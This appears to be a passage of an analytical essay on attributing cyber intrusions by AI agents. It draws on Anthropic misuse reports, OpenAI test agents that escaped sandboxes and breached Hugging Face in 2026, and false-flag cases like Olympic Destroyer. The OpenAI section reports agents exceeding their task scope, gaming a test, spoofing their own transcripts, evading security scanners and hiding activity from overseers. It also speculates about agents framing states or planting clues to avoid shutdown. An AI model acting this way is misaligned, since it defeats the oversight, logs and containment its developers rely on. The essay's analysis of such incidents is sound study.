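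Anthropic identified one operator as a Russian speaker and gave his online handle. It judged his methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and its attribution consistent with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. This wording is cautious, and the report gives no level of confidence. But the report does include indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had separately described one of the attack methods in July, so outsiders had more to check than they did with GTG-1002.

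The second operation, GTG-10007, targeted about fifty organisations. Its agents studied government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, searched for unknown flaws in security products, and collected public material on foreign armed forces. Thirteen of the agents ran on a schedule, and some work continued while the operators were away. A foreign ministry that detected the scanning might reasonably have suspected a Chinese intelligence agency or army unit.

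Anthropic traced the records to a group of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates studying computing. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. These details don't identify a sponsor. The students may have been working for a state agency through a contractor, or building a portfolio to impress employers. Anthropic says the collected material matched state intelligence priorities, but also that the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China, which is odd for a foreign espionage unit.

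### The model provider as a witness

Model providers now have evidence of computer crime that victims lack, because attackers give the model their instructions and cover stories. A victim of GTG-1002 could examine only the intrusion into its own network, while Anthropic could see about thirty targets together, the cover story the operators used, and the points at which they told the model to continue.

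Attackers can also reveal more than they need to. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that an Iranian group asked Google's Gemini model for help with a script that contained the group's encryption keys and the addresses of its control servers. This let Google disrupt much more of the campaign. Intelligence services have spent a lot of money trying to get this kind of information about foreign hackers.

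Evidence from AI providers is also more important now that an attack's sophistication is a poor guide to who is behind it. Anthropic found lone hackers running campaigns that would once have required a skilled team. A provider may be able to tell from an operator's conversations with the model that they are working alone and understand little of what it is doing.

Still, the provider sees only part of the incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten cases, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI. It identifies a class of incidents in which the developer sees the triggering event but not the harm, which occurs on someone else's systems. Under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, developers mostly have to report only after harm has occurred. A company that notices unusual activity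 may therefore have no duty to tell anyone until the victim has also noticed, and perhaps already blamed someone.

Providers can also see only how their own models are used. Anthropic says it could see how GTG-1002 used Claude but not what the group did with other systems. An attacker can lie about the purpose of a task, as that group did, so staff have to work out the real purpose from a large number of innocent-looking requests. Providers also have an interest in showing that misuse came from ingenious enemies rather than weak safeguards.

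Stolen access causes a more serious problem, because when attackers use a company's stolen access keys, the provider's records point to the company, which is another victim. One French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month on stolen keys, rotating them so that his requests mixed with those of the real owners. Criminals also resell stolen access through underground shops, so the person using a key may never have met the person who stole it. If the key belonged to a defence company in a rival country, a hurried investigator who correctly traced the attack to the company's account could still accuse the wrong government.

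### Models without a provider

Attackers can avoid the provider by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. They run the model on machines of their choice, so the developer never sees the prompts and no provider has records to search. The same is true of an agent that has copied itself onto stolen computers. The developer may be able to confirm that a captured file is its model, but thousands of other people could have downloaded the same file.

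ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, broke into cloud systems and ran a local model there during a campaign against American medical facilities. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli report on the same research, explains that this lets the group use the victim's computing power for free and avoid the monitoring built into commercial services.

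Investigators sometimes find part of the record anyway. Unit 42 reconstructed a session from May 2026 in which DeepSeek, a Chinese model, searched for vulnerable servers, tried to attack one, and failed. The researchers recovered the task that an operator had set at the start but no further human input. They could tell that somebody had started the agent, but not whether that person had watched it work or left it unattended. If the agent had later moved on to a target outside the original task, the same record would have been weak evidence of whether anyone wanted it to.

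Traces in the victim's network may fill some of this gap for now. The attack frameworks that Google observed in 2026 were fast but noisy, leaving recognisable traffic and code. These traces help to identify the tool, but they are less useful for identifying its user because several of the frameworks are free to download. Google also expects the frameworks to become quieter.

### How solved cases affect the next one

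In each of these investigations, people directed the AI. An analyst who has worked on several will expect the same in the next one, and will usually be right. But in the rare case where nobody gave an order, the analyst may assume that someone did without evidence.

The record is also less representative than it looks. Anthropic based one study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Accounts are used by customers or by people who have stolen customers' keys, so a search through banned accounts will nearly always find a human culprit. It would miss an agent that escaped from a company's own tests, as happened in several of the 2026 incidents without a human sponsor. A large collection of such cases is therefore weak evidence of how often an AI acts without a sponsor, though it will probably still make analysts more inclined to suspect a human sponsor in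 their next investigation.

Attacks that people direct are leaving fewer human traces. GTG-1002's operators made a few important decisions in each campaign. The Russian operator in GTG-20006 mostly adjusted his workflows, and exploit_agent could find and attack websites unattended. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that people were often overseers rather than hands-on operators.

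Until recently, a long intrusion with no sign of a person at work would have been a reason to suspect that nobody was directing it, but now it could just as well be a state's automated campaign. If exploit_agent's owners had secured their server and left out the Russian comments, its victims would have had little evidence of who, if anyone, was behind it.

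## Who was blamed when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to, and for about a week after stopping the break-in, the company did not know whose agents they were. They came from OpenAI, which had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent exploits a particular flaw in a program and retrieves a secret string, or "flag", as proof. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could fetch software packages through an internal server running Artifactory. Agents found that they could leave each other messages on that server, and later that they could use it to reach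 the internet.

Most of the known dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | An agent in a training run searched Hugging Face for a missing file, using a user's leaked access token | Apparently nothing | Apparently nothing |
| 26 May | Agents used leaked tokens to build web relays on Hugging Face | One team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Apparently nothing |
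| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and let the run continue | Nothing |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded Artifactory | Agents had gained administrator control; staff rebuilt the server and resumed tests on 7 July | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines, stole passwords and copied private data | Nothing | It detected the intruder and cut off its access on 13 July |
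| 16 July | Hugging Face published a notice | Somebody had breached Hugging Face | An AI agent had done it, but not which model or whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | No suspicion of its own agents | As before |
| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own cloud systems and set off an alert | Its test agents were misbehaving | As before |
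| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | Its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted responsibility publicly | As before | As before |

### How OpenAI found out

Accounts differ on when OpenAI detected the incident, mainly because they refer to different moments. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They connected the incident to Hugging Face on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts OpenAI's first query to Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's written report does. The report is probably right, since Willison was summarising a video of a conference talk.

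An alert about a separate attack led OpenAI to the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. Agents had broken into OpenAI's own cloud systems, though the company says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account on an outside storage platform, where agents had been keeping stolen data. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

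If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might have kept thinking of itself as a customer whose data could be at risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier times when OpenAI failed to notice or act on signs that agents were breaking out of their tests. But most of these signs concerned OpenAI's own network, so someone who stopped the June run would have prevented some of the harm without learning that agents were interested in Hugging Face.

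The hostname is the strongest reason to doubt that good forensic work would settle such cases. It pointed to the real source and was in Hugging Face's own records, although OpenAI's report doesn't give the date on which anybody noticed it. An investigator could have explained it as a sign of normal traffic, since OpenAI was a customer, or of an attack by an outsider who had hacked OpenAI's server. OpenAI's query of 17 July about its own data would have made either explanation more believable.

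Other parts of the trail led to innocent people. Agents worked through leaked accounts belonging to Hugging Face users, a container someone had rented from the cloud company Modal, and free services that take screenshots of web pages. An investigator who traced the attack no further than one of those users would have blamed someone who had only leaked a token.

This account of the discovery comes mostly from OpenAI, and Willison's timeline doesn't independently confirm it because it uses OpenAI's own presentation. Still, the account embarrasses OpenAI, which had presented itself as a possible victim, and Hugging Face could have contradicted it if it were false.

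### Whom people suspected in the meantime

Hugging Face was right about much of the intrusion before OpenAI came forward. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system that seemed to use software for security research, and named no state or criminal group. The company's analysts had used AI models to read the log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which let them reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days.

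Even so, the company assumed that there was an attacker. It considered that the model might be a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight one without any. It did not consider the true explanation, that a developer was testing its own model with the safeguards turned down. The company also mentioned "decoy activity" in the notice, which implies an intruder trying to mislead investigators. That may be accurate, but hundreds of agents repeating one another's experiments could leave traces that look like decoys.

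Fortune (2026) reported on 20 July that, according to Hugging Face's analysis, no human seemed to have started or directed the attack. In the same article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed the company had caught it before the "initiating humans" became involved. He was right that no human was directing the attack, but he still assumed that people were behind it. This is a mild form of misattribution, since he accused nobody, but a government official who made the same assumption would go on to ask who those people were.

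The press does not seem to have accused any state or criminal gang between 16 and 21 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* covered the notice, apparently without naming a suspect, though eSecurity Planet did write of "attackers". ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* mentions "days of speculation" before the admission, so people may well have guessed at culprits in less formal places. China came up in the coverage because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, to analyse the attack. American models had refused to do so because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from a hacker.

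The direct evidence for the scenario is therefore mixed. Hugging Face failed to identify the source of the intrusion and imagined an attacker who didn't exist, but it blamed no one in particular. It had little reason to name a culprit, because it had already shut out the intruder and reported the matter to law enforcement, and nobody was pressing it to retaliate.

### What the agents hid, and from whom

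OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt is from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

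Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer without doing the exercise. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, a motive that a victim was unlikely to guess. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have submitted those flags and passed.

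The choice of target might have helped a careful analyst narrow down who the intruder was. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. That suggests an interest in AI hacking tests, which would fit a spy, a rival laboratory or a student just as well as an agent taking the test.

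Agents also tampered with their own records for fear of being caught cheating. An agent would break out of its container and put its own program between itself and the system that ran its commands. The transcript then recorded one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" with no pause. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small experiments, though better forgeries would have been harder to find.

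If agents learned to do this thoroughly, the developer's logs would become much less useful for attribution. A company whose agents had broken into a foreign network might find only harmless commands in its records and deny responsibility in good faith. The agents could not yet hide their activity this well. Setting up the trick left traces in the transcript, they never managed to rewrite earlier entries, and their written reasoning, which they made little effort to disguise, gave them away.

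The deception was aimed almost entirely at software. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to fool people, and the strongest examples concerned Hugging Face. In one, an agent submitted malicious code to a private repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. Agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks. They disguised stolen tokens so that a scanner would not reject them, and one looked for relays that would pass for home internet connections. They did this to get the next request through, but a human investigator who later studied the traffic would have found the same misleading addresses, so an agent can confuse attribution without planning to.

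None of the agents told a person what was going on. A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling someone, but none in which one tried.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators studied and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say they noted in the text anything withheld that was important to their conclusions. They relied on AI models, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI traced the attack. The evidence is strong on the agents' goals and how they worked together, but weaker on whether a few of them hid something more serious.

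### How long other cases took to trace

Later discoveries showed that the activity had begun earlier and had more victims than first known. OpenAI's August report had mentioned one leaked token and a search for a biology file. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters investigation, reports what Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found months after the events of May. He found that agents had taken over two user accounts and, from 13 May, sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for ways in. He and others who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that the attempt succeeded.

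The table also includes the incident with test agents at AISI, the British institute.

| Incident | When it happened | When somebody noticed | When somebody traced it | Who traced it | Whom the victim first suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing of Hugging Face | From 13 May | Apparently months later | Partly by 26 August, more fully afterwards | OpenAI, then Wiedermann-Moeller | Nobody, as far as is known |
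| Relays built on Hugging Face | 26 May | Around the same time, when an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access | By 26 August | OpenAI | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Takeover of a customer's container at Modal | From 9 July | By 13 July, when Hugging Face contacted Modal | By 26 August | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | An unknown attacker using an AI agent |
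| AISI's test agents | By 28 July | 28 July | Apparently 28 July | AISI's security team | Unclear |
| RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and a dormant German wiki (both alleged) | Unclear | Unclear | After 21 July | Outside researchers | Unclear |

The delays seem to depend mostly on who noticed first. At AISI, the operator noticed first, and containment took about an hour. At Hugging Face, the victim noticed first, and the intruder was identified seven days after Hugging Face had cut it off. Nearly all of that week passed before anyone at OpenAI began looking, since making the connection took only about a day after the alert. The probing in May caused no harm that anyone noticed, and more than three months passed before even part of it came to light.

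Unit 42 usually needs six months to link a cluster of activity to a single actor, so a week is fast. But a government could make an accusation within that week, and a victim cannot count on the operator getting an alert. In the RubyGems case, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees were slow to realise that the company's AI was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged some of the incidents only after outsiders had reported them publicly.

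The May probing also shows that ordinary attribution methods can work on AI agents once somebody has described how the agents behave. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Reuters that the activity matched the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents "to a tee". He was comparing tradecraft, as analysts do with human groups. Analysts could not make that comparison in July because nobody outside OpenAI had seen these agents at work. They will have the same problem with the first intrusion by any new agent, and imitators can use the published descriptions to copy a known agent's behaviour.

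### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Critics have objected that these were badly contained tests and that talk of rogue AI excuses OpenAI. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, says that people at OpenAI decided to switch off safeguards and that the system followed the instructions in its prompt. Those instructions did call for complex attack paths. In his post, Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988 and that spread much further than he intended. Schneier also asks why OpenAI doesn't face charges under American computer-crime law.

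Cools is right that OpenAI, rather than the software, should answer for the damage. OpenAI gave hacking tasks to a persistent model, knew that its agents had already broken into the package server, and restarted the tests two days later. It also kept the ability to stop the agents and used it within hours of the alert, so the incident was not a loss of control in the strict sense.

His claim that the agents followed instructions is harder to defend. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University calls the attack almost entirely self-directed, because nobody had told the agents to choose Hugging Face. The transcripts support him. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope,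 then reasoned that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it anyway. OpenAI itself describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That is a forecast about future AI systems, which the evidence from July cannot establish.

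The victim sees the same intrusion whether it came from careless testing or from an AI that set out to escape. The negligence explanation does make the scenario more likely in one respect, because careless testing is the more common of the two. It also suggests an easier remedy, since better containment would have prevented the intrusion.

### Easier conditions than a crisis would offer

Hugging Face and OpenAI had an unusually good chance of working out what had happened. Both are American companies in the same industry, and OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. When OpenAI's staff found stolen credentials, they could contact Hugging Face and get a truthful answer the same day. A laboratory that found passwords belonging to a rival country's electricity operator would have a harder decision, because calling the operator would amount to confessing to a foreign government, and the laboratory's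 own government might forbid the call.

The admission carried some risk even in this friendly setting. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already told law enforcement about the intrusion, and that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Delangue said publicly that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. An accused government could hope for such goodwill from an ally, but hardly from an opponent in a military standoff.

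The agents also belonged to an existing developer that kept records and could recognise the name of its own server. In July, the decisive clues were credentials and an account that appeared in two companies' files. Without the second set of files, there would have been nothing to match them against.

No crisis was under way, either, so nobody needed an answer by a deadline. In his post, Schneier imagines the same break-in with a Chinese model from a Chinese company and concludes that it "would be an international crisis". That is a guess, but it describes a kind of misattribution that better forensics would not prevent. Investigators could correctly trace the agents to a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory could truthfully say that a test had gone wrong, and American officials might still conclude that the Chinese state was behind the break-in. OpenAI's explanation was believable partly because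 few people in the United States suspected the American government of wanting to hack Hugging Face.

The list of known cases is also skewed, because it contains only incidents that someone eventually traced to an AI system. If investigators blamed a criminal gang for an agent's break-in, the case would appear in the statistics on gangs. Nobody knows how many such cases exist, and there may be none, but the May probing went unrecognised for months at a company that had every reason to search its records.

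One change since July makes misattribution less likely. When Hugging Face was attacked, there was no well-known precedent to suggest that an AI laboratory's own test might be responsible, but there are now several. A security team that finds an unexplained agent in its network can now ask the big developers whether it is theirs, which helps most when those companies are willing to respond.

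## Evidence planted to frame someone else

OpenAI's agents left misleading addresses at Hugging Face only because the disguise helped their requests get through. Human hackers, by contrast, have planted misleading evidence to get someone else blamed. The best-documented case is Olympic Destroyer, a program that wiped computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It contained forged signs that North Koreans had written it.

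### Olympic Destroyer

The attackers launched the program on 9 February 2018, the evening of the opening ceremony. It disrupted the internet, broadcast systems and the Olympic website, and many spectators couldn't print their tickets, according to South China Morning Post's *Russia 'hacked the Olympics'*. It also disabled gates and lifts at several ski resorts, according to Dark Reading's *Russian Military Officers Unmasked, Indicted for High-Profile Cyberattack Campaigns*.

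Several clues pointed to the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that works for the North Korean state. The program erased files much as earlier Lazarus programs had, although researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky wrote on its research site, Securelist, that they considered this a weak link. A stronger clue was the "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's programming tools write into a file to list the tools that built it. The header matched one in a Lazarus program, and Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky as finding a "100% match" with known Lazarus components and no overlap with any other file it knew. The attackers had also used North Korean internet addresses, according to American officials quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018).

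Kaspersky's researchers exposed the forgery by comparing the header with the rest of the program. The header listed a version of Microsoft's tools from the 1990s, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 tools had a completely different header. The researchers concluded that the attackers had copied the forged header from a Lazarus file.

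A second copy of the program supported this conclusion. Someone in France had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, and its header appeared genuine. It also lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting a computer down. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had made this copy in a hurry and forgotten to add the forged header.

Kaspersky has given two accounts of how suspicious its researchers were at first. On Securelist, they wrote that the match had seemed too good to be true from the beginning. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, they first concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then reconsidered when they visited a hacked site in South Korea and found motives and methods that didn't fit. The researchers may have had different first impressions. In both accounts, something other than the header prompted them to check it, and a team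 with less time or less doubt might have accepted the match.

### How long the correction took

Kaspersky noticed the matching header on 13 February but didn't publish its proof of the forgery until 8 March, 27 days after the attack. Its researchers were certain that someone had planted the header but did not know who, according to SBS. They had shown that one piece of evidence against North Korea was worthless, but not that North Korea was innocent.

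A correct lead had been public since 12 February, when Cisco's research team, Talos, described the program, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case study by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. Talos noted similarities to NotPetya, malware that had spread around the world in June 2017. American prosecutors later accused the same Russian military unit of both attacks. But the security company Intezer found links to China, and Kaspersky found evidence suggesting Sofacy, a group widely believed to work for Russia, according to SecurityWeek. Recorded Future, another security company, found small overlaps with many unrelated groups and suggested that the attackers might have wanted to dilute the evidence. A false flag of that kind succeeds if investigators can't agree on who was responsible, even if it convinces no one of a particular story.

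*Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* (Rascagneres and Lee, 2018), published by Talos on 26 February, concluded that the evidence was contradictory and could not identify the attacker without help from traditional intelligence. By the previous day, anonymous American intelligence officials had already told the *Washington Post* that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean. They identified the GRU within 16 days of the attack, before Kaspersky published its proof, but gave the public little reason to believe them.

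Formal charges did not come until October 2020, when the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) named six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 and accused two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. It describes the attack as retaliation after Russian athletes were barred from competing under their own flag because of state-sponsored doping. The officers had allegedly begun breaking into the network of a company that provided computer support to the Games by 21 December 2017, and later took passwords from more than 16,000 of its machines.

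The indictment also contains evidence that investigators could not have found in the program. In the months before the attack, the officers allegedly studied samples of Lazarus malware so that they could imitate it. Shortly after launching the attack, they logged into a server in Moscow to look for news about it. The prosecutors don't explain how they learned this. In its press release *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the US Department of Justice thanks British intelligence, the South Korean government and companies including Google and Cisco for their help. The department also notes that the charges are only accusations. A trial is unlikely while the officers stay out of reach of American courts. Britain published its own findings against the GRU alongside the charges, according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks* (2020).

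The forgery had fooled several experts into blaming North Korea, according to Dark Reading, but no government seems to have acted on it. This was probably partly because the South Korean government was trying to improve relations with the North and had little reason to accuse it. Athletes from the two Koreas marched together at the opening ceremony, and Kim Jong Un's sister attended. Officials might have found the same evidence more persuasive five months earlier, just after a North Korean nuclear test.

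A false flag can also help the culprit after investigators expose it. Rascagneres and Lee warn that the culprit can deny a correct accusation by quoting the outside experts whom the false evidence misled.

### Three other cases

| Attack | Who appeared responsible | Misleading evidence | Who was deceived, and for how long | Government action on the false lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Destroyer (2018) | North Korea | Copied file header, imitated code, North Korean internet addresses | Several experts, for days or weeks | None known |
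| TV5Monde, a French broadcaster (2015) | Supporters of Islamic State | The name "CyberCaliphate", slogans and threats | French officials and press, for about two months | A terrorism investigation, but no known retaliation |
| Lazarus attacks on banks (reported 2017) | Russian-speaking hackers | Russian words in the code | Apparently no one for long | None known |
| Turla's use of an Iranian group's tools (reported 2019) | Iran | Genuine Iranian tools and servers | Unclear | None known |

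The TV5Monde deception was technically the simplest and apparently lasted the longest in public. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the broadcaster's channels off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its website and social media accounts. The attack came three months after the killings at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, so a jihadist attack on a French media company seemed likely. In June, the security company FireEye reported that the CyberCaliphate's website shared internet infrastructure with APT28, another name for Sofacy. Britain publicly listed CyberCaliphate as a GRU cover name in 2018, and France formally blamed the GRU's hackers for the attack in 2025. French investigators may have reached that conclusion much earlier.

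Lazarus was much less careful when it planted Russian words in malware used against banks. In February 2017, analysts at BAE Systems noticed that the malware used some of the words in ways a native speaker would not. The words appeared to come from an online translator, and the malware had other links to Lazarus. SecurityWeek suggests that the Olympic forgery might have been Russia's revenge for this attempt to frame Russians, although nothing in the indictment supports that.

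The Turla case is different because most of the misleading evidence was real. Turla, a Russian espionage group, took over tools and servers belonging to Iranian hackers and used them for its own spying. Britain's NCSC and the US National Security Agency exposed this in October 2019. They had seen Turla scanning networks in many countries for the Iranians' hidden access points, which the Iranians would have known how to find. Turla may have wanted only easy access to networks the Iranians had already broken into. A test like Kaspersky's would have found nothing wrong, because the tools really were Iranian.

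The NCSC itself had made the opposite mistake in 2017, when it described two of those tools as Turla's own.

### Whether an AI agent could do the same

According to policy research on autonomous cyber agents, these agents could imitate another group more easily than people can. Russians pretending to be North Korean would have to write convincing Korean and keep North Korean working hours. An AI agent could do both with little effort, and could switch to another disguise for its next operation. The same research describes this as speculative. Whether agents could also copy a group's deeper tradecraft is less certain, and their ability to do so might depend on their training data and hacking skill.

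The claim about language seems right, because current models write fluent Russian and Korean and probably wouldn't repeat Lazarus's mistakes. But good analysts already know that language and working hours are easy to fake, so fakes that take less effort should not fool them much more often. Journalists and politicians might be easier to persuade, as the headline about exploit_agent's "Russian hackers" suggests.

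It is harder to judge whether an AI agent could make a forgery as elaborate as Olympic Destroyer's. GRU officers allegedly spent months studying Lazarus and still attached a header that didn't match their program. An agent could check for such contradictions before releasing a forgery, perhaps more patiently than a person. Investigators could also use AI to look for them, and would need to find only one. They would have more chances if the operation involved hundreds of copies of an agent, since every copy would have to maintain the same disguise.

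I know of no documented case in which an AI agent tried to frame a particular state. OpenAI's agents tampered with their logs, but they did so to fool an automated scorer. An uncontrolled agent would need both the ability and a reason to frame a state. The policy research includes one possible reason, which it treats as remote: a runaway military agent's original orders might have included starting a war between two countries with false flags. An agent trying only to avoid shutdown might also plant false clues, but leaving fewer clues could often work just as well.

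Intercepted communications and human sources, which an intruder cannot easily control, could also expose a forgery. In the Olympic case, American officials had apparently found out about the GRU's role without Kaspersky's analysis.

However, such evidence would probably help less against an AI agent with no sponsor. In 2018 there were real officers to catch, and someone could watch their accounts and servers. If an agent acting alone framed North Korea, spies in Pyongyang could report only that they had found no sign of an order, and spies in Moscow would find nothing either.

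### Resemblance that nobody planned

An agent's attack can look like a state's even if the agent isn't trying to frame anyone. The Cisco Talos report points out that two unrelated attackers can use code from the same source, which makes their attacks look similar. Olympic Destroyer contained an example of this as well as a forgery. Two of its components shared a lot of code with other known malware, but only because their authors had all used Mimikatz, a freely available tool for stealing passwords.

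An uncontrolled agent seems more likely to be mistaken for a country's hackers by accident than to frame them deliberately, because an accidental resemblance requires no intention to deceive. The agent might download whatever public tools suit its task, including some that analysts know mainly from reports about one country's hackers. It could also follow a sequence of steps it had learned from those reports.

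Investigators need to ask how many other intruders would have left the same evidence. Tests for forgery don't help here, because nothing is forged. Suppose a rival state's hackers use a certain public tool in 60% of their intrusions, and an agent choosing its own tools would use it in 30%. Finding the tool should only double the odds that the state was responsible rather than the agent. Finding three such tools multiplies the odds by eight only if the choices are independent. If all three come in one popular package, they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

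Kaspersky's header was persuasive because, if genuine, almost nobody except Lazarus could have left it. That also made it worth forging. Investigators therefore have to check whether a clue is genuine and whether others could plausibly have left it too. An analyst who has just exposed a forgery may forget the second check.

The overall pattern of clues also does not show whether someone planned it. An agent that collects tools from everywhere would naturally leave links to several countries at once, but Recorded Future thought that a similar mixture in Olympic Destroyer might be deliberate.

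### The false flags that nobody found

Like the record of AI break-ins, the record of false flags is skewed because it contains only the cases that investigators exposed. Suppose they have exposed four. If that is 80% of all false flags, they have missed one, but if it is 20%, they have missed sixteen. The four cases could look the same either way, so investigators can't tell from them which percentage is closer to the truth.

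The exposed cases may also be unusually clumsy or unusually well investigated. Lazarus used bad Russian, and the Olympic attackers apparently released a copy of their malware without the planted evidence. The Olympics were also one of the most closely watched events in the world. Investigators might never have looked closely at an equally skilled forgery in an attack on a small shipping company.

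Perhaps few old false flags remain hidden, because hackers reuse servers, officers defect, and intelligence services can re-examine an old attack when they learn more about a group. Some false flags may also be known to the governments they were meant to fool but missing from public records.

In a crisis, though, a false flag can succeed even if it is soon exposed. Governments have staged pretexts for war that had to be believed only until the fighting began. TV5Monde's attackers avoided public suspicion for about two months, and even the anonymous accusation against Russia over the Olympics attack took about two weeks to appear. A government deciding whether to retaliate on the night of either attack would not yet have had the correction.

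## Why unexplained activity is put down to familiar causes

A forged clue matters only once somebody is looking for an attacker, and most computer trouble never prompts that search. Staff who find a system down or a server behaving oddly consider causes they have seen before, such as a fault, a thief, a disgruntled colleague or, in some organisations, a foreign spy. They are usually right, but each of these causes can also explain most of what an uncontrolled AI agent does, so the agent may go unsuspected for a long time.

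### How a familiar explanation absorbs the evidence

Engineers are normally the first to deal with an outage, and their job is to get the system working again. If a restart fixes it, they may close the case, and the restart may also erase the agent's program from memory before an investigator can find it. Records of past faults therefore include some incidents that nobody examined closely.

When investigators find signs of an intruder, they often suspect a criminal gang next, especially if the intruder was using the victim's computing power, which gangs steal to mine cryptocurrency. If no ransom demand arrives, investigators can suppose that the gang is still preparing one. If the intruder logged in with a valid password, they may suspect the employee it belongs to. The employee's denial counts for little because a guilty employee would also deny it.

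Analysts can attribute almost any unexplained activity to a hostile state. If an intruder took nothing, they can suppose it was preparing for a future attack, and if it took useless files, they can suppose the state has some unknown use for them. Governments keep their intelligence priorities secret, so it is hard to find behaviour that rules a state out.

Each of these additions may be reasonable, but each should also lower investigators' confidence in the explanation. Only some of the gangs that break in ask for nothing, so investigators who add that assumption without lowering their confidence will end up too sure. Psychological habits make a settled explanation harder to give up, but even an analyst without them would lean towards familiar causes, because those causes are more common.

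### A worked example with invented numbers

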